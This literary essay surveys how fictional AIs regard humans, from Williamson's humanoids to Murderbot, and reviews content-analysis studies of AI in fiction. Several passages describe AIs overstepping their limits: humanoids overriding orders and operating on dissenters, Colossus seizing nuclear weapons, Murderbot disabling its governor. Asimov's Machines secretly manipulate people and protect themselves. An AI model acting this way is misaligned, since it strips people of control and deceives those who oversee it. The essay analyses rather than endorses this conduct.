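The Core uses human brains because they are good at what they do, so it need not have a low opinion of them. Like Samuel Butler's horses, people are kept because they are useful. But they don't know about the arrangement and haven't been asked to agree to it, although the Core could have made them an offer if it respected them.

The Core values things by the purpose they serve. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 17.5*, traces the series to the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed evolution was moving towards a final union of consciousness, and says the Core pursues its own version of that end. If history has a goal, and the goal is a perfect mind, it can seem natural to value everything earlier by what it contributes, and so to treat a human brain as a temporary component.

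Purpose is a better standard than speed or purity because it at least explains why something should matter. But people can serve the Core's purpose and still have purposes of their own. A woman who steps through a portal to visit her mother has her own reason for the trip, even while the Core uses her through the network. The Core's present minds are also just as much a means to the Ultimate Intelligence as she is. And in *The Fall of Hyperion*, an artificial intelligence named Ummon reveals that there are two warring ultimate intelligences, one that develops from humanity and one that develops from the machines. If contributing to a god is what counts, then people also meet the standard.

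The Core's factions disagree about people. Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*, a study guide, sorts them into the Stables, who like humans, the Volatiles, who don't, and the Ultimates, who don't care because they just want to know everything. The Core can already predict 98.9995 per cent of human events up to 200 years ahead, but it is bothered by the events it can't predict. All three factions have the same information about human brains but want different things, so classifying people as processors settles very little about how to treat them.

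The Core attacks the human worlds and disguises the attack as an invasion by the Ousters, genetically modified humans who live outside the government's control. When the government's leader, Meina Gladstone, learns of the deception and the Core's location, she orders the destruction of the farcasters. She does not try to improve the machines' opinion of humanity, which would not have helped because the Ultimates had no opinion of humans. Destroying the farcasters cuts the Core off from its supply of human brains, strands people across many planets and sets off riots in which Gladstone dies.

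*The Matrix* (1999) has a similar arrangement. Machines grow people in pods and draw energy from their bodies while a simulated world occupies their minds. This is a poor way to generate power, because a body gives off less energy than its food contains. According to a popular story, the film's writers originally had the machines use human brains for computing, but studio executives asked for something simpler. *How to Solve AI Data Center Problems* points out that no publicly verifiable early script proves this.

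### Pests

*The Matrix* also contains one of the best-known machine insults to humanity. Agent Smith, a program that polices the simulation, tells the captured rebel leader Morpheus what he concluded from trying to classify the human species. He says that every other mammal instinctively reaches a balance with its surroundings, but people move into an area, multiply until they have used up everything there, and then spread to another. He says the only other organism that behaves this way is a virus, and he calls people a plague and machines the cure.

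Smith is wrong about the biology, because mammals have no instinct that stops them from overusing their surroundings. Predators, disease and hunger usually keep their numbers down, and without these the balance can disappear. Reindeer released on islands without wolves have multiplied, stripped the lichen and starved. People can at least notice that they are damaging a place and argue about it. Smith's comparison also doesn't support his accusation, because if humans behave like a virus by nature, they are no more to blame for it than a virus is.

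Smith soon gives another explanation. Once he is alone with Morpheus, he takes out his earpiece and admits that he hates the simulation, can't stand the smell of people and fears that it has infected him. He needs information from Morpheus so that he can leave. His disgust resembles that of Bisson's travellers, except that he can't withdraw, and his argument about viruses may be an attempt to justify that disgust scientifically. In the sequels Smith copies himself over nearly everybody in the simulation, and the machines have to accept human help to get rid of him.

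To call people pests is to treat them as an obstacle to one's own plans and to assume that their plans don't count. It doesn't require the belief that people are only organic computation, or even a low opinion of them. A mouse is a pest in a kitchen but an ordinary animal in a field, and rats are pests partly because they are clever.

Gregory Benford wrote a series of novels about a conflict between humans and machines. In *Great Sky River* (1987), a machine civilization, the mechs, has taken the planet Snowglade from its human colonists. The survivors wander in small bands and raid mech factories and depots for supplies. Centauri Dreams compares them to mice, which the mechs try to eliminate as people do in their buildings. Brown (2018), in *Man Against Machine*, likewise describes the humans as insignificant vermin to the mechs.

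The mechs do some of their harm without hostility. They are turning the green planet cold and dry because that suits machines better. At one point a cloud of tiny mechs working on the climate endangers the travellers, and Brown notes that this isn't an attack, since the people are in the wrong place. Like the machine that paved over a town, these mechs are indifferent to people.

The mechs that hunt people have a more recognisable motive. Kirkus Reviews (1987) describes them as retaliation for the raids, much as a householder sets traps after finding pests in the flour. The wider war between mechs and living things has an older cause. Reason's *Horror Stories for Bright People* explains that the mechs descend from artificial intelligences whose organic makers destroyed themselves. The mechs have come to regard biological civilizations as unstable and dangerous. Their history gives them some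 evidence for this prediction, although it ignores any civilizations that might have survived if the mechs had left them alone.

The Mantis, the most frightening machine in the book, is curious about human psychology and doesn't treat people as vermin. *The Great Sky River Trilogy by Gregory Benford* (Kleiner, 2019) calls it an "anthology intelligence", a single mind spread over many bodies, so destroying one of them doesn't kill it. It hunts the Family Bishop, one of the surviving bands, and kills their captain, Fanny. It absorbs the minds of its victims and uses their personalities to make works of art. It also protects a human settlement, whose leader, Hatchet, raids other mechs in return. When the Mantis shows off a grotesque reconstruction of Fanny and forces Hatchet to have sex with it, Killeen, the main character, shoots both Hatchet and the reconstruction.

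According to West, in *The Galactic Center Companion by Gregory Benford*, the Mantis is driven by a need to understand organic life, and its art is still alive. It studies people more closely than any other machine in the book does, so it isn't indifferent to them. If their suffering is a by-product of its work, it isn't malicious either. It may even admire people, but it doesn't respect their standing as persons. This is the reverse of Michelle Mason's example of Camille, who had lost her esteem for her husband but still respected his standing as a person. The Mantis's interest in people is what makes it dangerous to them.

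Persuasion doesn't stop the Mantis. It helps Killeen's group recover an old starship and, in the *Kirkus* account, is content to see them go because others are staying behind for its experiments. Kleiner reports that Killeen destroys the Mantis before he leaves, though it reappears two novels later.

Benford warns against assuming that such a mind is easy to understand. *If Homer Were to Write Science Fiction*, a 1987 Los Angeles Times review, quotes a remark that Killeen learned from his father, "Thing about aliens is, they're alien", and treats it as the key to the humans' survival. In a later novella, "A Hunger for the Infinite", Benford tried to write from a machine's point of view, and West admires the machine's nonlinear thinking. The Mantis's motives are less strange than its mind, since people are also curious and want to make art, and some human collectors have also had to kill what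 they admired to keep it.

Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in stories of the 1960s, are automated warships left over from an ancient war. Their builders ordered them to destroy all life, and they have gone on doing so long after the builders died out. Brown introduces them with the remark that machines that hated organic life were a popular idea, but the Berserkers don't need hatred to follow their orders. A Berserker would sterilise a planet where only moss grew as readily as one with intelligent life, so it can't be ranking its victims by intelligence or by anything else.

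The Berserkers divide people into "goodlife", who help them, and "badlife", who resist. The labels reflect only who is useful at the moment, not a moral judgment, and the order the machines follow covers the helpers too. They can also take an interest in how well somebody thinks. In one early story, a Berserker plays a board game with a lone pilot to find out whether its mind-scrambling weapon has disabled him. If he plays badly, it can attack. The pilot survives by arranging for his pet to make sensible moves for him while he can't think. If anyone in this history felt hatred, it was the builders, who had one particular enemy in mind but gave an order that covered everyone else as well.

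## Stories in which machines condescend, care or lose interest

A machine can have a very low opinion of people and still want only what is good for them. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947), machines come to an ordinary town to make everyone safe and happy, and end up forbidding nearly everything people do.

### From an order to a ban

Underhill sells androids, which are large, clumsy household robots. Walking home one afternoon, he finds a new shop staffed entirely by humanoids, small, graceful black machines from the distant planet Wing IV. A single great computer there controls them all. Each has a nameplate with their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

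The next morning a humanoid asks Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for its service. He says he would rather run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because people no longer need to care for themselves, and reminds him that its function is to obey.

Obeying people and guarding them conflict whenever somebody wants to do something dangerous, and the directive doesn't specify which comes first. The humanoids put guarding first, as do Isaac Asimov's robots. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay comparing the two authors, finds the same basic rules behind both.

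Most people welcome the early changes. The humanoids offer every household a free trial, and one of Underhill's salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer needs to work. A customer returns the android she bought a week earlier. The bank, impressed by the size of the humanoids' deposit, refuses to lend Underhill any more money. He is so upset on the drive home that he runs a stop light, and a humanoid helping the police pulls him over. It doesn't want to punish him. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that police will be unnecessary once everyone is "completely supervised".

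The humanoids' reasoning about driving also gives them grounds to ban almost any other activity, since almost everything people do is at least slightly risky and the humanoids could do it better. A human driver always risks an accident, and the risk may be worth taking as long as somebody has to drive. Once a humanoid can drive more safely, the human driver's risk brings no benefit that the humanoids recognize. The same is true of cooking, carpentry and football, and would be true of cutting paper with scissors.

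When Underhill mutters that the humanoids are too perfect, one answers, "Naturally we are superior." It explains that humanoids are metal and plastic while his body is mostly water, that they run on atomic power and have sharper senses, and that the mind they share never sleeps or forgets. QT-1, in Asimov's "Reason", had recited much the same list in the same magazine six years earlier, to prove that people could not have made him. The humanoid is trying to reassure Underhill, and goes on to tell him not to fear its power. But the ban follows from the directive only because the humanoid is superior, since a clumsier servant with the same orders would have to let him drive.

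The humanoids promise people happiness, but they think of it as something they supply, and their calculation leaves out the value of doing something oneself. On the evening before the humanoid visits his office, Underhill mends a sagging screen door with a hammer and nails, and he is whistling by the time he finishes. A humanoid would have mended the door without any risk of injury to him, but he would have missed the satisfaction of doing it himself.

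People who have lost their work and hobbies become miserable, and the humanoids have promised to eliminate human unhappiness. They can't give back the work and hobbies without also bringing back the danger, so they treat the person instead. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction mentions permanent tranquillization and prefrontal lobotomy, and Troynovant adds that the operation removes even the memory of having rebelled. Nobody can persuade the humanoids that they have made a mistake, because they interpret every complaint as a symptom to be treated.

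Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He built them after a terrible war to stop people from destroying one another, and he has been running from them for nearly fifty years. After he tries and fails to destroy their central computer, they operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful and convinced that he only imagined inventing them. A humanoid then notices that Underhill looks ill and asks what is wrong. Underhill lies to escape the same operation, gasping in the passage that Galaxy Press reprints that he has just found out he is "perfectly happy".

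Galaxy Press also quotes Williamson tracing the story's emotional force to his early childhood on an isolated frontier, where adults tried to protect him from all its hazards. Parents usually expect a child to outgrow their protection, but the humanoids never expect this of anyone, and Underhill could not get his car back however careful he was.

Williamson's humanoids work exactly as Sledge designed them, and a better-worded order would not have given Underhill's view any more weight. Adding freedom to the list of things they must guard might have saved Two Rivers, but the humanoids would still have decided how much freedom was good for people. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, presents the story as part of a conversation among science fiction writers, in which Williamson re-examined Asimov's helpful robots without going back to hostile ones.

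Williamson returned to the humanoids in *The Humanoids* (1949), a novel set on another planet some ninety years later. They again forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new, but Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the story. The main character, the physicist Clay Forester, fights them for most of the book but is grateful to them at the end. By then they have been working on his mind for years, so it is hard to tell whether the change of opinion is his own. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, may have proposed this ending.

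### Rule by secrecy and rule by threat

Unlike the humanoids, the Machines in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) don't tell people everything they are doing. They are four giant computers that manage the world economy, one for each region, and Earth is peaceful and prosperous. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, has noticed small errors, such as a surplus of steel and a canal that is behind schedule. The Machines should not make errors, so he suspects the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes them, of deliberately ignoring their instructions, and he wants to suppress it.

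The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that the Machines already allow for some disobedience in their calculations. She thinks the errors are deliberate. Each has damaged the position of someone connected with the Society, while doing as little harm as possible. The Machines must not let a human being come to harm, and she thinks they have extended this law from individuals to humanity as a whole. They protect themselves because humanity would suffer if it lost them.

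The conclusion favors the Machines, which are judging their own case. They may well be right, since the world has no wars and little want, but nobody can check their reasoning because they haven't shared it. Calvin says the knowledge might hurt people's pride and make them unhappy, which a Machine must not do. The humanoids give much the same reason for brain surgery. Asimov's Machines are far gentler, and the people they demote presumably find other jobs, but those people never learn why they were demoted and so can't dispute it.

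Byerley is horrified that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, since economic forces and the climate always determined that future. Her answer misses part of his complaint. The Machines have reasons for what they do, and they withhold them because they judge that people are better off not knowing. A drought has no reasons to withhold, so a farmer ruined by one hasn't been slighted. An earlier Asimov story hints that Byerley is himself a robot, so the character who objects on humanity's behalf may not be human.

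The computer in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) announces its rule to the world. Charles Forbin and his team build it to control the defences of the United States of North America. SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* quotes a speaker in the novel who recommends the new machine because it "shows no fear, no hate, no envy" and cannot act unless there is a threat. Colossus soon discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and demands to talk to it. The two link up and take control of both countries' nuclear missiles. EBSCO's plot summary reports that Colossus has saboteurs executed and, after catching people tampering with a warhead, vaporizes Los Angeles.

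The recommendation is accurate, because Colossus never shows any hatred. Its makers wanted a machine that would keep the peace by threatening to retaliate, and it uses the same method on them. They had assumed that only fear, hatred or envy would make such a machine dangerous, so they were sure that one without those emotions would be safe.

Colossus gives people slightly more credit than the humanoids do. When it threatens people, it expects them to understand and wants them to choose obedience, while the humanoids leave them no choice. This doesn't help the residents of Los Angeles, who die because of a choice a few saboteurs made. Colossus treats them only as a means of persuading everyone else.

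Colossus also plans to improve human life, and predicts that Forbin will come "to respect and love" it, as other people will. Forbin, who has just begged it to kill him, answers "Never!", but the novel's last word is a doubtful "Never?" Colossus could be right even if it has no feelings itself, since people have loved rulers who killed their neighbours. Its prediction still shows how little Forbin's present opinion matters to it, because it doesn't need his agreement now and expects to win it later by ruling well.

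### Manners among the Minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels describe a rich, spacefaring civilization in which humans live with artificial intelligences. The most powerful of these, the Minds, run its starships and the huge artificial habitats where most people live. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks writes that ships don't need anyone's help to run, and that those on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He gives this status to humans and also to drones, which are smaller machines of roughly human intelligence, so the Minds don't rank their passengers low for being biological.

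The Culture's machines are far more capable than its humans. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) cites a drone in *Excession* (1996) that needs less than two seconds to check all its systems, scan its surroundings and have a long conversation with itself. Some drones sneer at people in private. One "never could stand the squidgy great slow lumps", and another refuses to look for truth in the minds of mere animals. The diplomat Byr Genar-Hofoen's suit looks after him perfectly but can't help reminding him of it.

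Fetlińska attributes the machines' kindness to what they share with people. They have emotions and bodies, and they enjoy conversation and stories, including gossip about how former passengers' lives turned out. Her best example is the Sleeper Service, a ship that blames itself for encouraging Genar-Hofoen and a woman named Dajeil to begin a love affair that ended badly forty years earlier. When other Minds need the ship in an emergency, it insists that Genar-Hofoen first come aboard to meet Dajeil. She says she doesn't want to see him, and the ship's humanlike representative cries out that it brought him all this way just for her. The ship is fond of her, but it arranged the reunion without finding out whether she wanted one.

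Emotions can't be the whole explanation, though, because few machines in fiction are more emotional than Harlan Ellison's AM, which tortures people. Banks gives a more practical explanation in *Look to Windward* (2000). Anyone who builds a mind greater than their own has good reason to make sure it doesn't loathe them, and the Culture's machines keep something of their makers' character. Other civilizations in the novel tried to build "perfect" AIs without any of their makers' values. Those AIs didn't attack anybody, but they almost immediately left the material universe, so they were of no use to their makers.

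By the time of the novels, machines have been designing other machines for thousands of years. According to Banks's essay, the designers aim for an AI that wants to live, to experience things and to understand them, and that enjoys its own thinking. He doesn't list concern for people. He expects intelligent machines to find variety interesting, and says one would think it mad, and above all boring, to fill the universe with copies of itself. Curiosity gives a machine some reason to keep people around, but Benford's Mantis was curious about people too, so the Culture needs something more than curiosity to keep its humans safe.

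Banks explains that the Culture has no laws and relies partly on manners. If people behave badly, nobody speaks to them or invites them to parties, or sarcastic anonymous articles appear about them. Only violence brings firmer measures, and a drone follows a murderer for the rest of his life to make sure he doesn't kill again.

In *Excession*, the Minds hold one of their own to the Culture's manners. The Culture treats thoughts and memories as almost the only private property, and considers even trying to read someone's mind very bad form. A ship called the Grey Area reads the minds of biological people anyway. The other ships call it Meatfucker, despise it for this, and avoid its company.

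Other machines despise the Grey Area for how it treats people. This is contempt even in Michelle Mason's strict sense, because the Grey Area could have behaved better.

The Grey Area doesn't think people are worthless. In the novel it reads minds to find out who was responsible for a genocide, and it makes an old officer experience his victims' suffering in his dreams. The drones that call people lumps and animals are not disgraced as it is. The Culture's manners therefore seem to restrict what a machine may do to people but not what it may think of them. In Stephen Darwall's terms, they require recognition respect but not esteem. A rule about conduct is also easier to enforce than one about opinions, since Minds refuse to read one another's thoughts.

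The nickname casts some doubt on this flattering interpretation. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, the Minds regard the Grey Area's habit as something like bestiality. People who are revolted by bestiality don't necessarily see the animal as an equal. They may mainly feel that the human has degraded himself, and some Minds could be disgusted with the Grey Area for the same reason. Their rule protects people's privacy either way, but only the Minds that object for the victims' sake would be showing them respect.

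Manners also have limits as a safeguard. Shunning works only on a machine that wants company, and the Grey Area carries on alone. The other Minds still use it when they need a ship to carry Genar-Hofoen. A group of Minds has also tricked the Affront, a notoriously cruel species, into a war that will give the Culture an excuse to restrain it, and the Culture's human citizens know nothing about the plan. Every citizen has a vote, but on decisions aboard ship, Banks says only that "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen". The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Culture a liberal utopia with its own "dark places". One of these must be that humans couldn't make the Minds behave well if the Minds stopped caring what other Minds thought.

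### Golem's lectures

The machine in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* has no wish to rule anybody. The American military builds Golem as a strategist, but it has no interest in war and moves to a university, where it lectures to scientists. Lem published the opening lecture in Polish in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. The English version is part of Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*, where the two lectures are titled "About Man Threefold" and "About Itself". Fictional humans supply a foreword, instructions for dealing with Golem, and an afterword.

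Golem mainly attacks the belief that evolution is a long improvement that led to human beings. It argues that an organism only has to survive long enough to pass on its genetic code, so nothing pushes evolution toward good design. Early algae evolved to live directly on sunlight, which Golem considers brilliant engineering. Animals came later and have to get their energy by eating other organisms. Golem sees human reason as another makeshift solution, and thinks people have flattered themselves by treating it as a goal. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official website calls the criticism merciless.

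Golem's argument works quite well as an attack on human vanity, but it doesn't show that people are unimportant. An alga may have a more elegant source of energy than a person, but it can't understand a lecture. If evolution has no aim, every living thing is an accident, so being one is no disgrace. Golem itself exists because of a military contract, and it still takes its own thoughts seriously.

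In comments quoted on Lem.pl, Lem says that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of humans are his own, stated with more emphasis and pathos. He disagrees with Golem that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant. While writing, he concluded that a brain could exist without a personality, which is why Golem says that simulating a character would only constrain its mind.

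If Golem has no personality, it may have no contempt either, because it may not care how people measure up. Listeners who hear scorn in its lectures could be imagining it, as patients sometimes do when a doctor describes their condition bluntly. Golem ranks people below itself but still thinks them worth talking to for a while, unlike the machines in some other stories.

Golem then stops talking and leaves the human world, and Lem doesn't explain why. It may have left out of contempt, since philosophers expect contempt to lead to withdrawal. But it may also have respected its listeners and left because it wanted to develop beyond human understanding. To tell which, readers would need to know whether Golem would have stayed for a better audience, and its silence makes that impossible to find out. Banks's "perfect" AIs leave in a similar way, and nobody knows what they think of their makers.

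### Murderbot and its clients

The narrator of Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, which began with *All Systems Red* (2017), constantly complains about humans. It is a security unit, part machine and part cloned human tissue, that a company rents out to guard people on dangerous planets. It has secretly hacked the internal device that punishes disobedience and could now kill whomever it liked, but it uses its freedom mainly to watch thousands of hours of television serials. It privately calls itself Murderbot because it killed a number of its clients on an earlier assignment.

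Murderbot's low opinion of people comes mostly from its work. Clients ignore safety warnings, wander off without checking an area first, and trust equipment that the company bought as cheaply as it could. Like the humanoids, Murderbot believes that people are bad at keeping themselves safe, and it has strong evidence from its job. Yet when a huge creature attacks two members of a survey team at the start of the first book, Murderbot climbs into the creature's mouth to pull one of them out. It then coaxes the other, who is in shock, to safety, although it would much rather have kept its helmet closed and avoided talking to him.

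Murderbot also lets its clients make decisions. It tells Dr Mensah, who leads the team, when it thinks a plan is stupid, and if she goes ahead it usually goes with her as an armed guard. A humanoid with the same opinion of the plan would have stopped her. Murderbot seems to behave differently because it has spent its life as property under someone else's control, and it dislikes being managed more than almost anything.

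At the end of *All Systems Red*, Mensah buys Murderbot from the company and plans to take it home, where she would be its legal guardian. She is kind, and Murderbot likes her more than any other human. It leaves without telling her in advance because it doesn't yet know what it wants but is sure that it doesn't want anyone else to decide. Murderbot shares Underhill's objection to having his life run by a well-meaning caretaker, though here the caretaker is human and the machine is the one objecting.

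Later in the series, Murderbot goes back to rescue Mensah from a corporation. It is loyal to particular people rather than to humanity, though it also keeps rescuing strangers and complaining about it. Some of this may come from its design, since the company built it to protect clients and it hacked only the part that punished it. But the company also designed it to obey, and it gave that up as soon as it could.

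Murderbot's scorn never becomes contempt in the full sense, because Murderbot doesn't discount the interests of people it finds foolish. Its scorn is also limited to certain subjects. Murderbot considers humans hopeless at security but thinks very highly of some of the serials they wrote.

### Eleven machines compared

The machines appear in the order in which their stories came out.

| Work | What the machine values | Why it ranks people lower | What it does |
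|---|---|---|---|
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1921) | Work without masters | People are weaker and live off robot labour | Robots kill everyone except a builder who works with his hands |
| Asimov, "Reason" (1941) | Serving the energy converter it worships | Human bodies are soft, inefficient and need sleep | QT-1 takes over the station, treats the engineers kindly and keeps the beam steady |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Human safety and happiness | People are less capable and more fragile | Humanoids forbid risky activities and operate on those who resist |
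| Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | The welfare of humanity | People manage the economy less well | The Machines steer society in secret and quietly demote their opponents |
| Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | Peace and its own control | People know less and reason more slowly | Colossus rules by nuclear threat and destroys a city |
| Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | Revenge for its confinement | It gives no clear reason, and seems to envy them | AM kills nearly everyone and tortures the survivors |
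| Lem, *Golem XIV* (1981) | Understanding and its own development | Human reason is an evolutionary makeshift | Golem lectures people, then leaves |
| Benford, *Great Sky River* (1987) | Knowledge of organic life, and art | It gives no clear reason, and finds them fascinating | The Mantis hunts people and makes art from their minds |
| Simmons, the *Hyperion* novels (from 1989) | For some factions, building an Ultimate Intelligence | People matter mainly as components | The TechnoCore secretly uses human brains |
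| Banks, *Excession* (1996) | Experience, understanding and the respect of other Minds | People think far more slowly and nobody needs them to run a ship | Most Minds look after people, sometimes manipulate them, and shun a ship that reads their thoughts |
| Wells, *All Systems Red* (2017) | Its independence, its serials and a few people | People are careless about their own safety | Murderbot complains, and protects them anyway |

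## Patterns across many works and critics' explanations of them

Close reading can't show how common contemptuous machines are in science fiction, because anyone who looks for them will find some. A few researchers have instead sorted large numbers of works into fixed categories, a method called content analysis. They found plenty of danger and rebellion, but also many friendly machines. They mostly did not record why the machines behaved as they did, so critics have had to explain the pattern without that information.

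### What researchers have counted

Cave and Dihal's *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) is the best-known survey. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal went through 300 works and arranged what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope for much longer lives (immortality) and fear losing their identity (inhumanity).
- They hope for a life free of work (ease) and fear becoming redundant (obsolescence).
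- They hope that AI will fulfil their desires (gratification) and fear that people will stop needing one another (alienation).
- They hope for power over others (dominance) and fear that the machines will turn against them (uprising).

In each pair, the outcome depends on whether people keep control of the machines. A machine that does all the work is good for people as long as they can still tell it what to do.

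The 300 works include non-fiction. Besides *The Terminator*, *WALL·E* and "With Folded Hands", Cave and Dihal cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, the manifesto of the terrorist Ted Kaczynski and a White House report on AI. They were mapping themes and did not choose the works at random, so the total shows how widely they read but not how often each fear occurs.

Their categories describe what people stand to gain or lose, so machines with very different motives can end up in the same one. The robots of *R.U.R.* want no masters, AM wants revenge, and Colossus wants peace, but all of them belong under uprising. Williamson's humanoids belong under obsolescence until they start operating on people's brains, when they also belong under inhumanity. Golem is hard to place, since it only lectures people and leaves. Adams (2019) responded to the scheme with a gendered reading in *Helen A'Loy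 and other tales of female automata*, whose subject is relevant because the hope for gratification looks different to an artificial woman built to provide it.

The most systematic count is a Japanese study, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022). It covers 115 AI systems, from a cyborg in a 1912 work by Jaroslav Hašek to a 2019 character whose mind is controlled by slime mould. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues chose them with six critics and a writer from the association Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan. They looked for works from a range of periods and media, works that had influenced society, and machines with unusual features. They kept only the original from each group of similar machines and the most distinctive AI from any work that had several.

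The team recorded 20 facts about each system. Two experts scored those that could be put on a scale, such as how conscious the machine is and how much it looks like a person, and their scores agreed closely. A computer then grouped the systems by similarity, which produced four types. The largest, with 46 members, consists of humanlike characters such as Astro Boy. Another 26, including HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are "buddies", mainly vehicles and equipment that work alongside people. Another 25, including Skynet from the *Terminator* films, serve as infrastructure. The remaining 18 are simple, inflexible machines that can't learn much and often do damage for that reason.

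One score measured friendliness to humans on a scale from 0 to 1. Humanlike characters averaged 0.84, infrastructure 0.82, simple machines 0.58 and buddies 0.56. The average for all 115 comes to about 0.73. Skynet therefore belongs to one of the friendlier types, although these differences between types were not statistically significant.

The specialists kept originals and dropped imitations, so a hundred copies of Skynet would count once. That is a sensible rule for finding out what kinds of machine writers have imagined, but the resulting selection does not show how often audiences meet each kind. It therefore does not establish that about three-quarters of fictional machines like people.

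Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, were interested in the gap between killer robots and the problems that governments will actually face. Their study was part of the AI Policy Futures project. Arizona State University announced the project in *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (2018), complaining that people kept recycling the hopes and fears of works like *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. The researchers interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop, and analysed almost 100 recent works.

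In *Intelligence artificielle et science-fiction*, Michaud (2026) reports on 96 works from this century, all of which had either won a major prize, such as a Hugo, or appeared in a respected anthology. AI is at or above the human level in 52 per cent of them, and 89 per cent touch on policy or governance. AI is dangerous in 72 per cent, mostly because the story needs a conflict.

The 72 per cent figure and the Japanese study's finding of friendly machines could both be right, though they seem to conflict. They come from different samples, but even the same stories could produce both results, because a machine can be friendly and dangerous, as Williamson's humanoids are.

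### Danger is not a motive

None of these three studies has a category for motive. Uprising and danger describe what happens or could happen to people, and friendliness mixes how a machine feels with how it behaves. A coder would have to give AM and a Berserker about the same very low score for friendliness, though AM hates its victims and the Berserker is only following an old order. The same coder might not know how to score QT-1, who is fond of the two engineers but locks them out of their own control room.

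Michaud also watched about 40 films from the 1960s onwards and classified their attitudes to technology as technophobic, technophilic or ambivalent. *2001* and the film of *Colossus* are technophobic, the first *Star Wars* is technophilic, and *Demon Seed* (1977) is ambivalent. These labels don't indicate how a film's machines regard humans. The computer in *Demon Seed*, for example, refuses to carry out orders it considers pointless, so it may well look down on the people who give them.

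A 2024 study by Korać, which Michaud summarizes, comes closer to the subject of contempt. Korać examined nine films about robot apocalypses and found four recurring ideas: the disappearance of humanity, the moral indifference of robots, their psychological manipulation of people, and people's loss of control over their own bodies and minds. He suggests that all four stem from a deeper fear of being rejected and of not being recognized as a human being worthy of respect. That recognition is very close to what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, and the fear of being denied it would explain why a machine's low opinion can be frightening even when the machine does nothing about it. But nine films chosen for their apocalypses can't show how common the fear is in other stories, or whether audiences feel it.

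Researchers could count motives by recording each machine's goals and any reasons it gives for ranking people lower. They would often have to write "unknown". Counting the unknowns would be useful too, because it would show how much of the contempt people remember from these stories is their own guess.

Michaud kept to films because they reach more people than novels do, which is reasonable for someone interested in influence. Baker (2024), in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, likewise applies Cave and Dihal's scheme to well-known English-language films, including *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina*. But a sample of films will probably contain too much open hostility and too little condescension or private disdain, because it is easier to film a machine shooting somebody than an opinion the machine keeps to itself. Murderbot's scorn is funny because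 readers hear it and the clients don't, and Golem's takes up two long lectures.

Osawa and colleagues avoid that problem, since 93 of their 115 systems first appeared in novels and only seven in films. They also include Japanese works that few English-speaking critics discuss, such as Chōhei Kambayashi's *Yukikaze*, in which a pilot has to come to terms with his aircraft's alien judgment. But 107 of the 115 systems come from Japan or the United States, a bias the researchers acknowledge, and none comes from a work first published in China, India, Africa or Latin America. The researchers don't compare friendliness by country, so their figures can't settle the common claim that Japanese robots are friendlier than American ones.

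### Servants who revolt

The simplest explanation for dangerous machines in fiction is that stories need conflict, and it is probably correct. But it doesn't explain why the machines so often express contempt for people, since a flood or a bear can provide conflict without contempt. Critics who want to explain both the hostility and the contempt look for causes in human history.

Many critics begin with rebellion. In *Ancient dreams of intelligent machines*, an essay republished by Brewminate, Cave and Dihal call it the most potent fear about AI since *R.U.R.* and observe that each new technology gets its own version, such as HAL with the space race and Skynet with the rise of the internet. The theme is older than computers. Michaud cites work by Kevin LaGrandeur, who found dangerous artificial servants in ancient myth and in medieval and Renaissance literature.

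Dihal explains the uprisings of intelligent machines as slave revolts in her chapter "Enslaved Minds," published in *AI Narratives* (2020), edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, she presents part of the reasoning more generally. An intelligent machine would need humanlike qualities to do what people hope for, and those same qualities would give it enough autonomy to refuse.

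The Japanese data fit this reading quite well. The most common job among the humanlike machines is housework, followed by outdoor physical labour. Osawa and colleagues say that robots like those in *R.U.R.* reflect racial discrimination and slave labour.

Slavery explains resentment better than contempt. An enslaved person has every reason to hate an owner without thinking the owner stupid or weak, and might stop hating once free. To explain contempt, a story has to add something else, usually the owner's own way of thinking. Radius and Tik-Tok, for example, each adopt their owners' belief that some beings rank above others, but put themselves at the top.

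Dihal's explanation covers only some of the stories. Bisson's travellers have never worked for anyone on Earth. The humanoids are servants who refuse orders, which fits her argument, but they don't want to be free of service. A history of slavery doesn't always lead to revolt in fiction. Murderbot has been property, and it still protects people.

### Intelligence as a right to rule

People who defended slavery and conquest often claimed that their victims were less intelligent. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) traces that claim through Western history and thinks it helps explain why people expect intelligent machines to dominate them.

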